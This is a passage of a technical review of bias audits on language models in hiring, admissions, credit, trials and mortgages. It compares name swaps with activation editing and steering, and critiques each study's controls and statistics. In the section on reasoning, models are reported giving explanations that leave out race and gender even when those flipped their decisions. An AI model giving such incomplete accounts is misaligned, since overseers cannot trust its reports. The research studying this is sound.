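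### The case for a shared variable

The best reply is that Gemma's 85 percent comes from pairs not used in training. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that higher accuracy justifies more confidence, and cite results of around 85 percent on unfamiliar kinds of input. A large subspace does not guarantee high accuracy on new pairs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports two subspaces for carrying a digit in addition that covered just over half of the dimensions but worked on only 1.6 and 12.5 percent of new pairs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) treats transfer between types of problem as further evidence against overfitting. By that standard, Gemma's transfer from admissions to hiring suggests that the two decisions share a variable.

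This is a good argument that Gemma extracts something reusable from names, but the reusable variable could be social class. Nguyen and Tan don't mention keeping any names out of training, and 2,000 pairs would cover nearly all 400 names. The evidence for LLaMA is weaker. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues tested four explanations of how a model compares prices, and the two they judged wrong still reached about 72 percent accuracy, against a random baseline of 60 percent. Even high accuracy doesn't establish how the edit works, because *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found that this kind of search can return illusory subspaces as well as faithful ones.

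*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. Interchange accuracy mainly tests the second condition. To show that the subspace carries information about race, a researcher could check whether the model names a different race after the swap. Admissions decisions alone cannot test the third condition, because they do not distinguish a model that mistakes Jalen for a white applicant from one that recognises him as Black but ignores his race.

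The strongest evidence for a shared race variable is in the last row of the transfer table. The researchers trained the subspace in that row on prompts that stated race without using names, so it can't have learned the class or age associations of names like Deandre. It still reduced the bias between names from 12.04 to 4.41, while both controls increased it. Swapping it also worked better than the controls. The gap between white and Black acceptance rates fell from 15 to 7 points. Acceptance rose by 12 points overall, so the edit probably changed something besides race, and a stated race may have its own associations with class. Even so, training on one cue and testing on another is a much better test of a race representation than using names for both.

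### Training without the decision

An auditor can avoid the circle by leaving the admissions decision out of training altogether. Huang and colleagues did something similar with facts about cities. After they swap the continent of Tokyo into Paris, the model should say that Paris is in Asia but that its people still speak French. Their training objective therefore penalises both a failure to change the continent and a change to anything else:

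L = L_cause + average of L_isolate over the other properties

The second term raised their combined score for changing the right answers and preserving the others from 57.3 to 65.6 percent on new prompts.

When asked about Scott's file, the edited model should give Deandre's race as Scott's but leave its answers about Scott's age, gender, family income and grades unchanged. The auditor would apply the edit to the admissions decision only after training. If the edit then had the same effect as changing the name, this would be a real finding, since training had not required it. A smaller effect would be ambiguous, as in the loan example.

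The target answers for training should come from the model itself. If the model represents Jalen as white, that representation is what could affect its decision, even if Jalen is Black. Muratore and Mathis train on the model's own answers for a similar reason. On science questions that their model had answered wrongly, a subspace trained on the model's own probabilities transferred its answer in 86 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Their method also allows a rule that only answers to questions about the chosen property should change.

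A subspace trained on questions about race may still miss the representation that the model uses in decisions. Hu and colleagues found partly different neurons for stated race and for hints about race. Some properties may also be impossible to separate. In experiments on cities, Huang and colleagues could not isolate country from language or latitude from longitude with any of the five supervised methods they tried. If race and class overlap in the same way, an auditor could measure only their combined effect.

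## Résumé screening with race and gender directions neutralised

Race subspaces learned from admissions and hiring prompts often failed when the prompt changed. In June 2025, Karvonen and Marks reported that a simpler edit, which uses one direction for race and one for gender, transferred better. They computed the directions from short invented scenarios and applied them to real résumés. They wanted to remove bias from hiring decisions, but they also used the edit as evidence that models were inferring applicants' race.

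### Gaps that appear with a company description

The researchers started with 120 real résumés for information technology jobs and dropped nine very long ones. They gave each remaining résumé names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and the model decided whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. One told the model not to favour historically disadvantaged groups. Most of the published results are averages over the four instructions.

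When the prompt gave no details about the employer, four open models (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B) selected Black and white applicants for interviews at rates within 2 percentage points of each other. Karvonen and Marks then added job locations and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral's gap rose to more than 11 points and Gemma-3 12B's to 10, both in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash now favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. Meta's text included praise for varied backgrounds, but the gaps stayed about the same after the researchers deleted those passages.

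A strict selection rule had a similar effect. When told to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured Black applicants by about 5 to 8 points on average. When the three models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the paper reports no measurable racial bias under the Meta description, although its appendix shows that GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants by 2.7 to 5.4 points, depending on the instruction.

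Some of the increase may come from lower acceptance rates. In the simple setting, the open models accepted 86 to 95 percent of applicants, which left few decisions close enough for a name to change. With Meta's description, Mistral accepted only 40 percent. But acceptance rates can't explain the whole increase. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 82 percent of applicants both in the simple setting under one instruction and with Meta's description under another, yet its racial gap was 1.4 points in the simple setting and 7.5 with Meta's description.

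Later audits mostly find gaps in the same direction, but smaller. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job openings, without descriptions of company culture or instructions against bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. The anti-bias instructions in the earlier study therefore probably did not cause the models to favour Black applicants, though they may have affected the size of the gap.

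A more likely cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after this training and found that it made the advantages of Black and female candidates about five times as large. Prompts do little to undo the effect. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés and found that all of them favoured women, and that instructing them to be neutral did not meaningfully reduce the bias.

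The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and every model gave estimates 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions. Part of the difference came from wording, because the male versions used words such as "decisive" where the female versions used "empathetic". When the wording was identical, male names and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one prompted to act as a senior expert.

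### Reasons that leave out race

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. This reasoning was only a sentence or two long, which left little room to mention either. They therefore also examined Claude Sonnet 4, which writes longer reasoning, in a setting where it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. They read its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the demographic signal, and again found no mention of race or gender as a factor.

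In the published example, Claude screened the same résumé under two names, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times, it noted about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and a military background, and criticised the format. It called Tamika "interview-worthy despite some format issues" but rejected Todd partly because of his "outdated resume format". The two applicants differ in both race and gender, so this pair alone cannot show which one mattered.

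Other models mention race more often. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same résumé dataset. They found unspoken preferences of 3 to 5 points for women in five models and for Black-sounding names in five. They count a bias as unspoken if the model cites it in at most 30 percent of the decisions that flip. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, against 6 percent for GPT-4.1. Even Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash cited race often enough to exceed the 30 percent limit in some versions of the test, although the software that detects such mentions tends to overcount them.

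An auditor therefore cannot conclude that race had no effect just because a model's explanation doesn't mention it. Asking for reasons also doesn't reliably make decisions fairer. Tan and colleagues found that it could increase bias in some models.

### The edit in practice

Karvonen and Marks took their directions from a set of 116 scenario templates that a language model had written for Tamkin and colleagues. Each is about a paragraph long and describes a decision such as whether to hire someone or grant credit. The researchers took the difference in means at every layer and whitened it, which means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. While the model read a résumé, they applied the midpoint edit to both directions at once, changing the activation v at every layer and token position to

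v′ = v − (v·uᵣ − bᵣ)uᵣ − (v·u_g − b_g)u_g

where uᵣ and u_g are the race and gender directions at that layer, and bᵣ and b_g are the midpoints between the group means along them.

The midpoint mattered because setting the projections to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to answer. *Centered Ablation* (2026) offers an explanation for the last layer. Activations there cluster far from the origin, along a component that nearly all texts share. If a concept's direction overlaps with this component, removing that direction also changes the activations of ordinary text, and a large enough change makes the output collapse.

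Whitening also helped the Gemma-3 models, but the edit then no longer follows the straight line between the group means. Suppose the means differ by (3, 4), as in the earlier example, and the standard deviations are 1 and 4. Whitening turns the difference into (3, 1), and an edit along that direction subtracts (3.9, 1.3) from the original difference. This leaves the groups (−0.9, 2.7) apart, a distance of 2.8 compared with 5 before. Later layers could use the remaining difference to tell the groups apart, so the edit does not guarantee that information about race is gone.

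The two corrections can also interfere with each other. If the race and gender directions are not at right angles, moving an activation along one changes its position along the other. Suppose the cosine between them is 0.2 and race is corrected first. Moving an applicant's activation 10 units to the gender midpoint then leaves it 2 units from the race midpoint.

### Interview rates after the edit

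With Meta's description, the open models interviewed the following shares of applicants, averaged over the four instructions:

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |

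The edit reduced the average racial gap to less than 1 percentage point in all four models. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias across all their tests is typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. These figures are averages, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. Gemma-3 12B's average of 0.2 points combines gaps of up to 1.8 points in favour of Black applicants with one of 2.7 in favour of white applicants. Under one instruction, women kept an advantage of 5.4 points. Each group has about 222 decisions per instruction, so a 1-point gap amounts to about two decisions.

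The paper also reports that the edit changed acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points, but this figure comes from the simple setting, where there was little bias to remove. With Meta's description, Gemma-3 12B's overall rate rose by 13.5 points and Mistral's fell by 6.8. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. That explanation fits Mistral, whose rate for Black applicants fell to roughly its rate for white ones, but not Gemma-3 12B, whose rates for both groups after the edit were far above even the favoured group's rate before it.

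The researchers checked for wider damage with MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. These losses are modest, but MMLU does not measure whether a model has become more lenient towards job applicants.

### The college test

The college test replaced names with membership of an alumni network. It used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly white ones, Georgetown and Emory. Before the edit, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After it, they favoured applicants from the mostly white colleges by 1.0 and 2.1 points respectively.

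Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges may also signal prestige, region or academic focus. They consider the edit their strongest evidence that the models inferred race, because the race direction came from separate scenarios that signalled race without these colleges. If an edit derived from one cue removes the effect of another, the two cues probably affect the decision through something they share, and race is the obvious candidate. The edit also tests whether race affects the decision. *Beyond the Name* (2026) points out that being able to recover a group from a résumé does not establish that the group affects hiring decisions.

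Region is a weak alternative explanation, since Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta. A simple preference for prestige doesn't fit well either, because it should have helped the mostly white colleges, Georgetown and Emory, which usually rank higher than Howard and Morehouse. Prestige could still matter, since *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that educational prestige still influenced hiring decisions after demographic bias had fallen. The small gaps after the edit favour the mostly white colleges, as they would if the edit had removed race and left prestige in place, but they could also be due to chance.

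The race direction may carry something else that both names and colleges suggest, such as a disadvantaged background, and this is harder to rule out. A model that gave applicants credit for overcoming disadvantage would favour both Lakisha and a Howard graduate, and the edit could remove both effects. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that demographic and educational stereotypes partly overlap inside a model, and that removing features linked to race increased racial bias.

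The affiliation may also count as a qualification, whatever the applicant's race. Keita and colleagues warn that they cannot separate race from the content of the affiliations in their résumés. When they asked four models to identify the applicants' groups, the models correctly identified nearly all the Black versions but only 8 percent of the white ones. For the rest of the white versions, the models usually answered that they could not tell. Georgetown may likewise not indicate an applicant's race, in which case the college test would compare Black applicants with applicants of unknown race.

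Control edits with random or unrelated directions could help separate these explanations, but Karvonen and Marks report none in their paper or its appendices. Their formula also edits gender together with race, so the result does not isolate the race direction. Morehouse is a men's college, although a preference for women would have counted against its graduates.

Controls of this kind can change a conclusion. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), an edit along an age direction reduced the rate of stereotyped answers by 3 points, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. An edit along a religion direction reduced the rate no more than random directions did. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used a placebo closer to the college test, a direction computed from two sets of names of the same race. This placebo changed decisions much less than a direction between races did.

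A control can also test whether an edit is specific to one group attribute. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing a gender direction from a Mistral model lowered the measure of gender-related recommendations by 0.169 and changed the race measure by only 0.004. For the college test, the most useful check would be to apply the race edit to a pair of mostly white colleges that differ in prestige. If the edit also narrowed the gap between them, the direction would have to encode more than race.

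### A closed gap is not a counterfactual

Even with good controls, setting race to the midpoint would not show how the model would have treated Lakisha Washington if she were white. If the edit gives everyone the same race value and the model uses no other information about race, the gap closes regardless of how the model treats applicants at that value. Mistral treated neutralised Black applicants much as it had treated white ones, so its result happens to resemble that of a swap. Gemma-3 12B selected 59 percent of Black applicants for interview before the edit and 67 percent after it. The rate for the same résumés with white names was 48 percent, so an auditor who mistook the 67 percent for the white counterfactual would wrongly conclude that these applicants would have done better as white people.

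Swapping an applicant's represented group, rather than neutralising it, would have required only a small change to the method. Karvonen and Marks had already computed each group's mean projection to find the midpoint, so they could have set a Black applicant's projection on the race direction to the white mean instead. They could also have steered from a neutral point towards each group, as Cyberey and colleagues do.

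Closing the gap between groups is also a weaker condition than Kusner's counterfactual fairness, which has to hold for each person. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points overall, but its answer changed with the name in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical profiles. In about 1,460 of those, the applicant with the white name got the interview. An edit could close the gap by making the pairs that favour each group equal in number, while thousands of decisions still depended on the name.

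## A steering audit of trials, credit, admissions and medicine

In January 2026, Cyberey, Ji and Evans made the fullest case so far that editing activations is a better audit than editing prompts. For each file, they steer the model's activations from a neutral point towards one group and then towards the other, rather than stopping at neutral, and record how the decision changes. In simulated trials and loan decisions, these edits produced gaps between groups that editing the prompts had not.

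### From example texts to a slope

The audit takes six steps:

1. The auditor chooses a decision and a number that measures it, such as the probability that the model labels a loan applicant "Bad".
2. She states how that number ought to behave. For race and gender, the requirement is invariance, meaning that the number should not depend on the group.
3. She collects texts that express the group and computes a steering vector from them.
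4. She uses further texts to pick the layer and set the vector's length.
5. She runs every file through the model at eleven steering strengths, λ, from −1 to 1.
6. She fits a straight line to the results. The model violates invariance if the slope is further from zero than a threshold she has chosen.

The vectors come from an earlier paper, *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025). For gender, the researchers showed a model sentences about people and asked which gender each one described. They gave every sentence a disparity score,

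s = P(female) − P(male)

which is the probability that the model's next word is "she", "woman" or the like, minus the probability of "he", "man" and so on. Sentences with scores between −0.05 and 0.05 counted as neutral. The researchers subtracted the average activation of the neutral sentences, h̄, from every other activation h, and averaged the results for each gender, giving more weight to sentences with higher scores:

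v(female) = Σ s(h − h̄) / Σ s

Suppose one female sentence scores 0.9 and lies at (4, 2) relative to the neutral average, and another scores 0.3 and lies at (0, 2). Their ordinary mean is (2, 2), but weighting by score gives (3, 2), which is closer to the sentence with the higher confidence score. The steering vector is the difference between the female and male weighted means, after each is scaled to length one.

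This method relies on the group the model associates with a text. If the model classifies a sentence in African American English as a white speaker's, the method counts it as white. In tests on eight models, Cyberey and colleagues found that a sentence's position along the gender vector correlated with its disparity score at 0.85 to 0.98, matching or exceeding the correlation for a vector computed as a simple difference in means.

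The audit then changes each activation to

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λkv̂

where v̂ is the vector scaled to length one and ρ is the activation's position along it, measured from the neutral average. Subtracting ρv̂ puts every file at neutral, and λkv̂ moves it a chosen distance towards one group. The edit applies at one layer and at every token position. If the average probability of "Bad" is 45 percent at λ = −1 (male), 40 percent at 0 and 35 percent at 1 (female), the slope is −5 points per unit of λ.

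A slope can miss some kinds of sensitivity. If steering towards either gender raised the probability of "Bad" by 5 points, the line would be flat and the model would pass.

### How long is one unit?

Cyberey and colleagues compare these slopes directly with the gaps from text swaps. They describe Llama-3.1-8B's slope of −5.11 in credit scoring, for example, as men being 5 percent more likely than women to get a "Bad" label. Whether that is right depends on the scaling factor k, which the appendix defines as

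k = |(ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) / (s⁺ − s⁻)|

Here ρ⁺ and s⁺ are the position and disparity score of strongly female texts (the 90th percentile among the female ones), and ρ⁻ and s⁻ are those of strongly male texts (the 10th percentile among the male ones). One unit of λ therefore corresponds to one unit of disparity score, which is half the change from a certain prediction that a person is a man (−1) to a certain prediction that the person is a woman (1).

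On that scale, the slope is half the gap between the two ends. Llama's slope of −5.11 would mean a difference of about 10 points between a fully male and a fully female applicant, if the response is linear. A text swap compares two groups, so the comparable steering effect is the slope multiplied by the change in λ that the swap causes. That change could be two units for an unmistakable cue and much less for a subtle one. Unless the auditor measures it in the loan files, they don't know how large a change in group cues one unit of λ represents.

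The length of a unit also varies between models. Suppose strongly female and strongly male texts are 10 apart along the vector. If their disparity scores are 1 and −1, then k is 5 and the eleven settings span the distance between those texts. If a less confident model gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5, then k is 10 and the settings span twice that distance. The same invariance threshold is therefore stricter for the less confident model.

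The neutral point may not carry over to a new task either. When Cyberey and colleagues applied their gender vector to a pronoun test in 2025, most sentences fell on the female side of neutral, including many for which their small model gave male pronouns a higher probability. They had to re-centre the activations using a third of the test's examples. According to the 2026 appendix, resetting the starting point leaves the slope unchanged, which is true if the response is linear. If it isn't, an audit with a misplaced neutral point measures the slope in the wrong place.

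### Results in four tasks

The researchers audited Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, along with specialised models for law (Saul-7B), finance (Fin-Llama3) and medicine (Med-Llama3). For credit scoring, they used 1,000 profiles from a German data set with 20 variables each, such as savings, housing and length of employment. A gender field read "female" or "male" in the text swap and "unknown" under steering. Llama showed a gap of 0.7 points in the text swap and a slope of −5.11 under steering. Fin-Llama3 rated women 1.1 points worse in the text swap, but its slope under steering was −3.66, in women's favour.

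The trial task adapts an experiment from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The model must convict or acquit a defendant when the only evidence is a transcript of the defendant's words, in either African American English or mainstream white English. In a separate version, it chooses between life imprisonment and death. Cyberey and colleagues used 500 pairs of sentences and asked each question five times. Saul-7B convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often (the paper's text gives around 2.5), while its slope towards the Black end of the race vector was almost 20 points.

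Both methods showed only small effects in admissions and medicine. In Nguyen and Tan's admissions task, changing the name moved acceptance rates by at most about half a point, and the steering slopes never exceeded 1.5 points. The largest gap came from a text swap that stated race and gender alongside the name, which led Qwen to favour Black applicants by 3.2 points. Steering with two different race vectors gave slopes of 0.9 and 0.1 points, so steering does not always give the larger estimate.

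For medicine, the models answered four-option exam questions. For the gender test, the researchers discarded questions in which the patient's sex could affect the outcome. They measured accuracy as the probability the model assigned to the correct option. Most differences were below 1 point, but accuracy can be equal even when the errors differ. For example, a model could wrongly send men to surgery as often as it wrongly sent women home.

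### Names that approach the steering result

If Llama's larger gap in credit scoring is real, text with a strong enough gender signal should also produce it. Cyberey and colleagues tested this by replacing the gender field in the loan profiles with a first name. They took the names from US Social Security records and sorted them by the share of girls among the babies given each name.

The names' positions along the gender vector correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of girls among babies given each name. The vector was made without baby records, so this is good evidence that it represents gender. The next table compares the effects on the "Bad" rate. Negative numbers favour women, and the two steering columns use vectors from different sets of texts.

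| Model | Steering, stereotype texts | Steering, self-descriptions | Gender stated | Names at the extremes | Names at least 90% one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −4.82 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −0.93 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.78 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3 | −3.66 | −2.15 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

(The appendix exchanges two of Qwen's numbers, −1.78 and −1.30.)

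Swapping names has an effect in the same direction as steering in all four models, including Fin-Llama3, where stating the gender had the opposite effect. This is the paper's best evidence that steering can predict the result of an untried text swap. An auditor who ran only the version with a gender field would have missed Llama's 4-point gap.

The agreement in size is less convincing, because Llama's −4.26 is the gap between names, while −5.11 is the change per unit of λ. The two match if changing a boy's name to a girl's moves the model by 0.83 units of λ. If it moves the model by the full two units, steering predicts a gap of about −10, more than twice the observed one. The researchers measured each name's position only in the prompt "The gender of [name] is", so we don't know how far the names move the model in the loan files.

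Llama's gap also depends heavily on which names are included. It is −4.26 with only the most gendered names, but shrinks to −1.26 with all names that are at least 90 percent one gender. A name given to girls 90 percent of the time is still a strong signal of gender, so gender alone should not produce such a large change. Names used almost exclusively for one gender may also differ from the rest in age, origin or popularity. For Qwen, restricting the set to the most gendered names slightly reduced the gap.

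It is also odd that "Gender: female" moved Llama's rating much less than a girl's name did, since the field states gender explicitly. Either the model handles a stated gender differently, or the names conveyed something besides gender. Johfre found that first names suggest age, so the second explanation is a serious possibility.

### Two vectors that agree

Cyberey and colleagues also argue that steering is more consistent than text swaps. They computed each vector twice, from two different sets of texts, and compared the slopes, then compared text swaps that used different cues. In credit scoring, both gender vectors gave negative slopes in every model. In the trial task, the slopes from the two race vectors always had the same sign. With text swaps, Llama's racial gap in convictions was −1.4 points when dialect was the cue and −14.4 points when the prompt stated the defendant's race.

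The two vectors do not always give consistent results. Saul-7B's slope is almost 20 points with the dialect vector but 4.6 with the other, which the researchers attribute to using different layers and scales. In admissions, Llama's two race vectors give slopes with opposite signs, −0.15 and 0.25, although both are close to zero.

We should expect some agreement because the vectors are similar. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and the cosines ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 for gender and from 0.58 to 0.84 for race. Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the two sources clearly share something, though they may share more than the group.

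The first gender vector comes from sentences ChatGPT wrote using words for stereotypically male or female traits. In half of them, the researchers replaced explicitly gendered words such as "she" with neutral ones, which leaves the traits as the main clue to gender. Steering towards "female" may therefore also make an applicant seem gentler or more cooperative, and a model might consider such a person a better credit risk whatever their gender.

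*Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal* (2022) introduced the other source to find linguistic features of racial stereotypes in text. *Marked Personas* (2023) recounts that Black and white Americans described themselves once as they were and once as if they belonged to the other race, and that the descriptions of imagined Black identities contained the most stereotypes. A vector from these texts could therefore agree with a vector from dialect because both encode a stereotype of Black people, rather than because both represent group membership.

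The vectors from both sets of texts may share another component because the extraction method records activations just before the model names the group. In the 2025 tests, the best layer for Llama-3.1-8B was layer 25 of 32, late enough that the vector could partly encode the model's preparation to output the word "female".

A placebo edit would help here, and Cyberey and colleagues do not report one. For the trial task, an auditor could build a vector the same way from mainstream English and another nonstandard dialect spoken mostly by white people. If steering along that vector also raised convictions, the race slope would partly measure a reaction to nonstandard speech. Hofmann and colleagues ran comparable checks on text swaps rather than steering vectors, and concluded that a general dislike of dialects or of nonstandard English could not adequately explain their results.

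### Did the rest of the file keep its weight?

The researchers' direct test for off-target effects asks whether steering changes how much the model relies on other facts in the file. For each variable xᵢ, such as credit history, they computed a Sobol index,

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

the share of the variation in the score y that one could predict from xᵢ alone. Suppose half of the applicants have a good credit history and an average "Bad" probability of 0.30, and the other half have a poor history and an average of 0.50. The variance of these two averages is 0.01. If the total variance of the scores is 0.03, the index is 0.33, which happens to be Llama's actual value for credit history.

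In credit scoring, steering changed the indices of the five most important variables by at most 0.01 each. Stating the gender changed them by up to 0.02, and adding names changed them by up to 0.07. For Qwen, adding names raised the index of the checking account from 0.15 to 0.22. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering isolates gender from the information relevant to the decision.

The index cannot support such a broad conclusion. If the edit made every applicant seem poorer and added 0.05 to every score, the averages would become 0.35 and 0.55, but their variance would still be 0.01, the total variance 0.03, and the index 0.33. The index would therefore not detect even a large off-target effect if it shifted every score equally. The test detects only changes in the relative weight of the listed variables, which do not include impressions of class or character.

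The comparison also favours steering, because steering applies the same push to every file at a given setting, whereas names differ between files and so add variation. In the admissions task, unlike in the credit task, steering disturbed the weight of GPA at least as much as names did. Ministral's index for GPA was 0.63 without any cue, 0.60 with names, and 0.58 or 0.59 with steering. For Llama, names lowered the index by 0.01 and steering lowered it by 0.01 to 0.03. Cyberey and colleagues, however, describe the admissions results as similar to those for credit.

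*SteeringControl* (2025) applied five popular steering methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the models in this audit, and found that poor combinations of method, model and target could severely affect behaviours that nobody had meant to change. Small changes in Sobol indices do not rule out such side effects.

### Stated race points the other way

The trial task produced the most awkward results for the steering audit. The table gives the difference in conviction rates in percentage points, where a positive number means a higher rate for Black defendants.

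| Model | Dialect | Race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

When the prompt called the defendant "a black man" instead of "a white man", all four models convicted less often, by 6 to 15 points. But they all convicted more often when the researchers steered them towards the Black end of the race vector.

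Steering may expose a bias that does not appear when race is mentioned explicitly. If so, the word "black" triggers caution learned in training, and steering bypasses it. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar difference between explicit and implicit bias in 12 earlier models. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 chose adjectives such as "intelligent" and "ambitious". When asked about the speaker of a sentence in African American English, it chose "suspicious" and "aggressive". The models also chose the death penalty more often for such speakers. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) fits this explanation. Training that reduced a model's explicit racial bias raised its implicit bias from 64.1 to 91.4 percent, but putting racial names in the prompt lowered it again.

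Alternatively, the edit may change something besides race. A vector made from dialect may encode informality, low education or a stereotype of criminality, any of which could lead to more convictions. Cyberey and colleagues make a similar point when they say the features behind Saul-7B's decisions may overlap with its representation of race. If so, the slope of almost 20 points does not measure what would happen to the same defendant if only his race changed.

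The dialect column is a problem for the first reading. Dialect is the covert cue that revealed hidden bias in the older models, yet in three of these four it slightly lowered the conviction rate. The differences are small (Llama's 1.4 points is 35 of 2,500 answers), so they are better read as no effect than as a preference for Black defendants. Cyberey and colleagues report that the models often failed to associate a sentence's dialect with the race of its speakers. That could explain the small gap, and it would make dialect a poor test of hidden bias in these models.

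There may also be no single answer. Hofmann and colleagues regard prejudice against a dialect as a different kind of bias from prejudice against an explicitly named race. If a model represents a person's stated race and dialect separately, a vector built from speech measures only the dialect, and no single slope describes how the model treats race.

The standard for confirmation must also be the same in every task. In credit scoring, Cyberey and colleagues defend the steering result by finding a text swap that agrees with it. If text swaps can confirm a steering result, the large opposite gap for stated race must count against steering unless some other text swap supports it. They could look for one as they did with names, by keeping only the pairs in which the model reads one sentence as Black and the other as white. They already use disparity scores to identify such sentences. If the conviction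 gap among those pairs rose towards the steering slopes, it would give the hidden-bias reading support that it now lacks. The auditor would still have to repeat the comparison with sentences that differ in formality but not in perceived race, since a model biased against informal speech would produce the same rise.

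## Mortgage decisions that look fair but reverse under steering

In the simulated trials, steering produced racial gaps that changing the dialect did not. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft from May 2026 by Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann, reports a more extreme mismatch in mortgage decisions. Changing applicants' names had almost no effect on a model's approvals, but steering along the internal difference between the names turned nearly all the approvals tested into denials. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity, conclude that a model can make fair decisions while keeping a racial bias that an intervention can bring back. The strength of the evidence for this conclusion depends mostly on the size of the intervention.

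### Twenty-two pairs out of 1,500

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Each application listed a credit score band, an income, a loan amount, the loan's share of the property's value and one of ten US counties. The two applications in a pair differed only in the applicant's name, with one from a list of 15 white names and the other from a list of 15 Black names. The researchers restricted Gemma-3-12B, a 48-layer model from Google, to two answers, A to approve or B to deny. They recorded the margin, the model's score for A minus its score for B. A positive margin means approval, and a margin near zero means a close decision.

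Gemma approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. Its answer differed in 22 pairs, of which 12 favoured the white name and 10 the Black name (p = 0.83). Based on these counts, the true gap is probably between 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black names and 0.75 in favour of white names. The margins did not differ significantly either. Approvals rose with credit scores, so Gemma was using the financial information in the applications.

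The result is better than equal averages alone would suggest, because the name changed 1.5 percent of individual decisions, compared with 15 percent for Llama-3.1-8B in the hiring audit by Gao, Jiang and Yan.

### A difference that grows through the layers

The researchers then averaged the activations at the last token of each prompt, separately for Black and white names. At every layer, they subtracted the white mean from the Black mean to get a race vector μ. Its length rose from close to zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann think the model amplifies information about race and removes it just before answering.

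But activations also grow from layer to layer. In another Gemma model, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) measured an average length of about 940 at the first layer and 42,900 at the last. In the mortgage study, μ was about 1 percent as long as the activations both at layer 24, where it begins to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. Each layer also rescales its input before using it. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), this makes an activation's direction matter far more to the next layer than its length. If μ grows only in proportion to the activations, later layers do not receive a stronger signal about race.

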